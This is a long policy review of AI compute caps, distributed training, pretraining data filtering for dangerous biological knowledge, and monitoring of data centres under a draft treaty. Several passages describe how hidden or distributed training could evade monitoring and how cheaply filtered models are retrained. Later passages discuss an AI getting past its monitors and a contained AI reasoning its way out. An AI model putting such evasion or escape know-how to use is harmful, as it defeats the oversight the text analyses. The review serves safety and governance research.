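A cap may itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run.

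Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains up to 2023 and found that two changes of this kind accounted for 88% of them on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. All the smaller improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Much of the measured progress may have come from developers putting more compute into designs they already had. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a cap would end that growth.

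*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives an idea of progress without it, using a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score, on fixed data, as fast as possible. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate a limit with R = 100 would last almost ten years.

A policymaker might reasonably conclude that relying on ten years would be wrong, because the contest leaves out better data, and allowing for data raises Gundlach's figure to about 2.2. The experiments behind the scale argument also used small models, with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the conclusions depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways researchers might get round a shortage of compute, such as predicting more accurately from small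 experiments or finding improvements that need no experiments.

Better data could also sustain progress under a compute cap. The Epoch AI essay notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Ho's best guess for overall progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that agree on a much narrower range, with the compute requirement halving every six to eight months, or falling by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure concerns training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running models.

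The table shows how long a limit would last at each rate.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | Small models, fixed data (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 (low end in Barnett) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
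| 20 | Best guess for catching up (Scher) | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | Weighted average for catching up (high end in Barnett) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

#### If AI does the research

These lifetimes assume that g stays constant, but it could rise if AI systems take over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes on new research tasks quickly enough and the amount of research each chip can do grows quickly enough.

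Recent data suggest that the first condition is probably met and the second is borderline. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5, while research effort grows by 0.86. The ratio of the two is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. The model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow progress.

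The treaty would come close to the situation in this model, since it would limit new training but let people run existing AI systems. If those systems were good enough at research, g could rise after the treaty took effect.

### Training across many small sites

The treaty's 16-H100 limit for unmonitored clusters is based on the assumption that a serious training run needs many chips in one place. Data centres normally link their chips at 400 gigabits a second or more. With newer methods such as DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. Each site then shares a compressed record of its changes, which household broadband is fast enough to carry, and the sites average the changes and continue training.

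Rahman, who also works at MIRI, modelled a developer who keeps every site within the 16-H100 limit. Passing the treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take less than $2 million of hardware. Reaching the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> would take tens of millions of dollars, and California's 10<sup>26</sup> several billion. The cost climbs steeply because averaging many copies of the model wastes computation and because a small site lacks the memory for a model of the ideal size. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the model would be only about as good as one trained in one place with a fifth of the compute.

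The estimate for the treaty's threshold is the best supported of the three. The largest published DiLoCo run, which trained Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, already about half the limit. The estimate for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a long extrapolation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

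A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that none sees a workload large enough to report. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this would probably be hard to detect unless the companies share information.

A treaty would make slow, hidden training more worthwhile. Today a very long run defeats itself, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake it. Rahman calculates the longest run worth attempting as

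T = 1 / (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. These currently grow by factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, so T = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would cut the growth rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which makes T about two years. A group with few chips could then keep training more than five times as long before its model was out of date, though each extra month would give informants and inspectors more time to find it.

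### More ability from longer running

Developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more computing time per question. Reasoning models do this by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. According to figures Epoch AI collected, this improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

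A tenfold gain of this kind divides R by ten. If R was 100 and g is 3, the threshold's remaining life immediately falls from 4.2 years to 2.1. The extra computing happens after training, so a cap on training doesn't cover it.

Barnett points out a limit to this problem. If a model is dangerous only when it runs on a very large number of chips, only big clusters can run it that way, and the treaty would already be monitoring those. But some harmful tasks may need far fewer chips. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

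### Models are much easier to run than to train

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, but a few chips can run the trained model. Training processes trillions of tokens, while answering a question may take only thousands. Running a model at all mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights.

The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so such a model would fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unregistered. At 16 chips per copy, the cluster that trained the model could run 625 copies at once if it had 10,000 chips, or 6,250 if it had 100,000.

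Once a dangerous model exists, controlling large clusters is no longer enough. Governments would also have to monitor what people run on small ones, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

Ordering the developer to delete the model would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Developers make many copies during training, when they spread the model over many chips and regularly save its weights in case something fails. A one-terabyte copy fits on a portable drive. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and the developer would be best placed to do this. A government that had deleted every copy could still fail to convince its rivals. Barnett would at least monitor what the developer runs from then on, but a copy might have left before the monitoring began.

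### What the remedies would cost

#### Lower thresholds

Governments could lower the training threshold as methods improve, but they would have to lower the hardware limit too. If the threshold fell to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 16 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks instead of two years. To restore the two-year training time, governments would need to cut the limit to fewer than two H100s.

At that point the rules would cover almost anyone who owns a modern AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that monitoring has to start with a large share of the world's compute or expand over time. In its example, g = 3, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Faster progress would bring small owners under monitoring sooner.

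#### Memory limits

Chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed are especially useful for hidden training because they let a small site hold a larger model. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster's computing speed is below the limit.

The memory limit would impose little burden, since most research workstations and standard eight-chip servers fall well below it. Rahman's results cast doubt on Barnett's suggestion that it might be enough to deal with distributed training. The limit would raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run by only about half, although the developer would need around five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. The extra sites would require more purchases and more staff, any of whom might report the project, so the limit would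 mainly help other kinds of enforcement. It would also not stop anyone from running a one-terabyte model.

#### Restrictions on research

The treaty's research restrictions are the most direct way to slow the weakening of compute limits. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions, and would aim them at work on general AI capabilities and distributed training. Governments could keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly.

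Restrictions that slow software progress could make a compute limit last much longer. If they held progress to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, a limit with R = 100 would last more than 11 years. But the 50% figure is an assumption about how well the policy would work, and no country has tried it.

Barnett sees some reason for optimism because few people can advance the frontier, and a government would find it hard to recruit them secretly. Researchers could still move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might refuse to open classified laboratories to inspectors. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

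The scope of the rules is another problem. If better data drives much of the progress, as Ho suspects, a ban on new algorithms would not stop that progress. Governments would also have to regulate the companies that prepare training data, and that work is much harder to separate from ordinary software and publishing. Wider restrictions would stop more useful research.

### Which losses are permanent

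Barnett rates each development by how hard it would be to undo. Political failures such as weak enforcement or a refusal to accept inspections are reversible. A failure of chip monitoring is also reversible, because governments could switch chips off instead. Advances in distributed training, the spread of untracked chips and the failure of research restrictions would be difficult to reverse.

Barnett rates five developments as "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that make training thresholds obsolete, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help. These ratings are judgements not based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound for published methods and weights, which nobody can withdraw. The ratings also fit the case for prevention that Barnett and Scher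 had already made in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

Governments may not notice when they have waited too long. The formula gives a date only if R and g are known, and nobody can measure R before a dangerous model exists. Barnett therefore recommends taking the easier steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places and developing ways to tell training from inference.

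## Restricting what a model is trained on

Data is much harder to withhold than chips, because anyone can copy a dataset for almost nothing. Much of the worrying material is also already public. For *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei, Che and colleagues collected more than ten million distinct viral sequences from one public repository to test a biology model. AI models can also write new training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write harmful documents to check a filter.

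Restricting data cannot stop a developer who has the chips and wants a dangerous model. It can achieve more when the developer cooperates and leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most people who wanted to misuse one would have to start with a model released by a big developer, then find the missing material and train the model on it themselves.

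Some developers already filter training data in this way. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI complained to Fortune that the large companies reveal very little about how they do this. Most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller models.

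### How data filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the fullest public trials of data filtering. It had six steps:

1. Choose the topic. The team chose facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, so that it could publish the results. A public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge.
2. Classify the documents. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the training documents passed a simple search for those terms. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then check the rest.
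3. Remove the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything that failed the search, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.
4. Train from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not the team had filtered its data.
5. Test the result. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately.
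6. Try to teach the knowledge back. The team trained the finished models on the biology papers to see how quickly they would learn the missing material.

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology, and the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. At least at this scale, a developer can avoid Bostrom's dilemma about stunting by removing one area of knowledge and keeping the rest.

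However, the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests factual knowledge more than the practical skill of making a weapon.

### How cleanly a filter cuts

Filtering had a much smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. The score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin above chance by a third. Performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment had little room to show a larger effect.

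The same work shows that choosing a classifier is hard. The classifier that did best on artificial documents used a large Claude model. But adding it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged made the filter worse, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

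A filter that removes whole documents also misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them, and in the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

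Replacing tokens worked best. It made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents had the effect of only about 30 times less compute. Models trained with either filter scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

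These results depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Rathi and Radford also point out that a classifier finds text *about* a topic, which is not quite the same as the text that makes a model good at it.

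Developers of biology models can filter more cleanly because databases already label each sequence by species. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can say exactly how much the exclusion reduced Evo 2's other abilities, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

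In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained filtered and unfiltered versions of a different design, ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences, at five sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions grew with model size. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. On some other viral families, the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

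### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Filtering training data withstands fine-tuning better than attempts to remove knowledge after training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid the best of those alternatives but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

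Overcoming this resistance costs very little, though. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as enough to recover what filtering had removed, and estimate that a run costs about $50. The table compares this cost with that for the biology models, assuming an hour on an H100 costs $4.

| Model and missing material | Retraining | Result | Cost of chip time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion parameters, biological threats | 305 million tokens | Regained the lost test performance, on Maiwald and colleagues' reading | about $50 |
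| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences | $47–79 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters, viruses of eukaryotes | 50 steps on related species (Wei and colleagues) | Predicted an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training | about $3 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters, viruses of eukaryotes | 2,000 steps on many species (Wei and colleagues) | Came close to an unfiltered protein model at ranking mutations | about $116 |

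Compute limits would not catch retraining on this scale. The Deep Ignorance run takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 1/800 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. A single chip can finish it in about ten hours.

These prices don't include the cost of finding the data or account for the skill needed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The difficulty of finding data protects language models more than biology models, because the data missing from biology models is mostly public. Fine-tuning also takes less skill than it used to, because AI coding agents can help with it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering biology models' training data slows or deters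 misuse but doesn't block it.

A model that regains some performance is still far from being able to cause harm. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes, then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. That virus was not in any of its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Evo 2 scored 0.59, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Wei and colleagues also describe the abilities they recovered as modest and not readily exploitable.

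#### Whether larger models relearn faster

Filtering gets more effective as models grow, but it may also get easier to undo. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give the clearest account of why both can happen. In one experiment they trained models on records of chess games but withheld some or all of the practice in replying to check. They found that

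odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where f is the share of the practice they kept, and the odds are those of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger. The formula compares models that are equally good at the rest of the game. A model with no practice in replying to check still has odds(0), which it gets from everything else it has learned. Early in training, odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1). Later it was about 1.4%, so the gap had widened.

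The unpractised model had still become much better prepared to learn. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing practice, the most advanced chess models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data a new model would need, or up to 7.5% counting the restart of training. In chess and web text, the data needed fell about tenfold each time a normally trained model's odds at the same stage rose by a factor of 2.7.

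A 7-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern after researchers removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from its training data. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same point. The filtered model's score poorly predicted how fast it would learn, so a low score on a knowledge test can be falsely reassuring.

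The biology results partly conflict with this. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Some of the difference probably arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to begin with, which makes any amount of retraining a smaller share of the total, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Marosi and Antal mostly measured how much training was needed to reach a fixed level of skill, which is easier than matching an unfiltered model that also improves with size. The fixed level seems more relevant for dangerous knowledge, because a person who wants to do harm only needs a model that is good enough, whether or not it matches an unfiltered one.

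#### Making relearning harder

A developer can also train a model to be bad at the topic. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the cost of undoing Deep Ignorance rose by the same factor, it would still be only about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about biology, but this did not clearly help and often increased the models' knowledge.

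Slow relearning may not even show that a model lacks the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the Deep Ignorance models. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's weights left its outputs unchanged but made it slower to retrain than the filtered model, although it still had all its knowledge. Some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights are arranged, and an attacker who understood the arrangement might be able to retrain the model faster.

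### Documents supplied at run time

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material can still use that material if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But every defence they tried, including this one, failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

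The other main experiments did not test this. Chen and colleagues recommended testing it in future work, and Rathi and Radford worry that a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found with a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues expect the same problem in protein models that look up related sequences while they run.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the extra danger is limited, because a person with a search tool could read the documents without the model's help. This is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less reassuring for one that can combine many papers, plan experiments and correct a beginner's mistakes, which a beginner with the same papers could not do alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly rates filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models but advises against relying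 on it alone.

Filtering is easier to maintain if the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders cannot freely fine-tune the model and the developer can control the model's search tools. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a single filtered model that consults a restricted library when a trusted user asks.

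A developer might also use filtering to contain its own AI. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its overseers. Rathi and Radford would also remove information about the traps and monitoring that developers use to catch such behavior. A system that had never read about its monitors would have to work out for itself how to get past them. However, filtering seems better at removing precise facts than general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. This filtering is also hard to combine with using AI for safety research, because that research requires the papers the filter would remove.

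### Controlling access to biological data

If retraining is cheap and getting the data is the main obstacle, governments and scientific institutions could restrict access to the data. *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. Most biological data would stay open, and restrictions would tighten at each level. The proposal focuses particularly on data that laboratories have yet to produce.

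Biology models are the strongest case for restricting data, because experiments suggest that their performance on a group of viruses depends heavily on training examples from that group. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from training, performance fell mainly on those families. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one of the species in a genus, and it quickly learned to predict the missing species too. When they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, much less of the learning carried over to the missing genus. Removing a single dangerous species would therefore achieve little if its relatives stayed in the public databases. A useful restriction would have to cover a whole genus or family, including many viruses that researchers study to make vaccines.

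Existing genome sequences probably can't be withdrawn, since researchers around the world have copies. New experimental results are a better target for restrictions. A list of genomes shows which viruses exist, but a model could learn what to alter from measurements of how particular mutations change a virus. Few laboratories can produce such measurements, so a small number of institutions could agree on who may see them.

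Restricting training data would hinder legitimate research. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what models know about viruses could hold back vaccine design, which matters most during a pandemic. A system for vetting researchers would need to approve them quickly in an emergency and give scientists in poorer countries a fair chance of access.

### Whether ignorance can contain a general reasoner

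These restrictions assume that a model cannot work out what it hasn't been taught. Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) challenges this assumption. In the story, a human civilisation somewhat cleverer than ours notices stars changing brightness in a pattern and recognises it as a series of images from outside their universe, which is a simulation. They have years to study each image. From a small amount of data they infer the physics of the outer world, and they eventually trick its slower-thinking inhabitants into helping them get out.

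The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens for its developers. Yudkowsky argues that even brilliant scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. One bit of evidence can halve the number of possible explanations, so N bits can pick out one explanation from 2<sup>N</sup>. A law of physics that takes 1,000 bits to write down could in principle be identified from little more than 1,000 well-chosen bits, and a single photograph contains far more than that.

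A result from physics seems to point the other way. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much an agent can gain from what it observes:

ΔH ≤ ΔH<sub>blind</sub> + I

Here ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state, measured in bits. ΔH<sub>blind</sub> is the largest reduction the agent could achieve without observing the system, and I is the number of bits the agent's observation gives about the state.

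Suppose an agent wants ten coins in a closed box to all show heads. Each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the agent can only turn coins over. Turning over coins it can't see doesn't improve its odds. If it sees three coins, it gains three bits of information and can make those three show heads, but the other seven stay random however clever it is. This suggests a way to contain an AI regardless of its intelligence. If an escape requires more bits of information about the outside world than the AI has, the AI cannot carry it out reliably.

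The two arguments are compatible. Suppose the ten coins are tied together so that they always show the same face. An agent that knows this can look at one coin and set all ten. The limit still holds, because the tied coins contain only one bit of uncertainty in total. Yudkowsky's humans succeed by discovering such connections, and the formula doesn't limit how many an agent may already know or work out.

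Touchette and Lloyd's limit also measures uncertainty, not harm. A 128-bit password contains very little information but could open an entire archive. Each document the agent then reads counts as new information, so the limit protects the developer only if someone also blocks the agent from learning more.

Yudkowsky's argument also relies on demanding assumptions. The humans in his thought experiment have a vast amount of thinking time for each bit they receive, and what they need to know follows from laws they can discover. They can also eventually act on the outer world. But many dangerous facts are accidents of evolution or history, and discovering them may require experiments or an enormous amount of computation.

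Marosi and Antal's experiments show both cases on a small scale. They trained some chess models only on games without checks. When these models first encountered a check, their top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as for fully trained models. Most of what makes a good reply follows from the rest of chess. They also trained a model on written formulas for molecules but withheld practice in marking where a ring of atoms closes, which depends on a notational convention. The model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two steps of practice.

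A strong reasoner might derive some weapons knowledge, such as general chemistry and engineering, from textbooks that no developer would want to remove, but it would have more trouble guessing the measured properties of a particular pathogen. Wei and colleagues found signs that Evo 2 had learned something about excluded viruses from its other biological data. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, a simple statistical tool could use the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model. The tool was trained on 5,600 laboratory measurements, so the predictions did not come from Evo 2 alone.

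Limiting the total amount of information would do little to restrict a modern model. A model with 6.9 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 110 billion bits. A viral genome of 30,000 letters takes up only 60,000 bits, since each letter is one of four and needs two bits. The developer therefore has to know in advance which small pieces of information are dangerous, including pieces that are dangerous only in combination. It also has to keep them from the model after training, which means controlling what the model can read on the network.

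## Watching data centres and other physical activity

Limits on chips and training runs need checks, because a country that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to keep its own promises. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would depend on finding clusters of about 120 H100s whose owners want to hide them. Monitoring can provide some of these checks, and it can also cover the physical steps that would turn an AI system's output into harm. Covering those steps matters most for models that are already public.

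Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of large AI projects into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that:

- owners used their declared chips as they say they did
- this use keeps to the rules
- known data centres do no large-scale work that their owners haven't declared
- nobody has a large hidden data centre, or many small ones that add up to one.

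A cheat will attack whichever task the verifier does worst, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part.

### What outsiders can see

Governments can begin monitoring data centres and other physical activity without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need, and satellite imagery is among those that need little or none.

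Private researchers now do much of this work in public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds and measures AI data centres. From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse with rows of cooling units, lines of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units reveal the most, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from its fans, and work back to the chips:

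IT power = (number of cooling units × capacity of each) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power needed per chip

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, and the power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server and network around it.

An estimate based on seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, came to 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Other estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects four out of five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. Its analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

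Satellite images are good at exposing false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. But the Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites or monitoring activity inside finished ones.

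An outside observer can establish that a large site exists, when it was built and roughly how much power it can use. Images don't show who rents the chips or whether they are training a model. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The database leaves out most older sites and many smaller ones, so the missing compute is not necessarily hidden. But most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where companies file public permits and announce their projects, which a government trying to conceal a data centre would not do.

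### How much could stay hidden

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI conclude that a search for secret data centres can't be the main safeguard. It might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW, and most data-centre power goes to ordinary computing, so a state could hide AI chips among other machines. The amount of computing chips can do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year, which makes hidden sites harder to detect from their power use.

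Such a site could quickly exceed the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per run. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s would reach that limit in a little over two days.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves, from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare what the plants produce with what owners declare. Existing chips are the main difficulty. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be missing from honest purchase records or listed in the wrong country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from known chip supplies, and a companion article estimates it from what Chinese models need. The newsletter published both because nobody had settled the total.

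Neither Scher and Thiergart nor Baker and colleagues give a percentage for the compute that could stay hidden. A rough calculation shows how small a share would matter. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose inspectors found 99% of them. The missing 1% would be 20,000 chips, which together could do the following at half their peak speed:

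| Size of training run | Time needed by 20,000 hidden H100s |
| --- | --- |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) | 14 hours |
| 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (an estimate for GPT-5) | 39 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (Aguirre's proposed limit) | 19 months |

Splitting the chips between many sites would slow the work, though probably not enough to reassure a rival. Tracking has to be almost complete to enforce a low threshold, but it can have some gaps if the threshold is very high.

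### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Access to the buildings makes monitoring much easier. In the simplest scheme, owners declare their chips, and inspectors visit to count them and check the identity of a random sample. Cameras record the chips between visits, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened the equipment. Inspectors can also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

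All of this uses existing technology. It can prove that the declared chips are still in place and unaltered, but not what they are computing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could deal with that too. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Companies already keep most of these records, so the plan needs no new inventions. Inspectors could also enforce rules that a FLOP limit can't express, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

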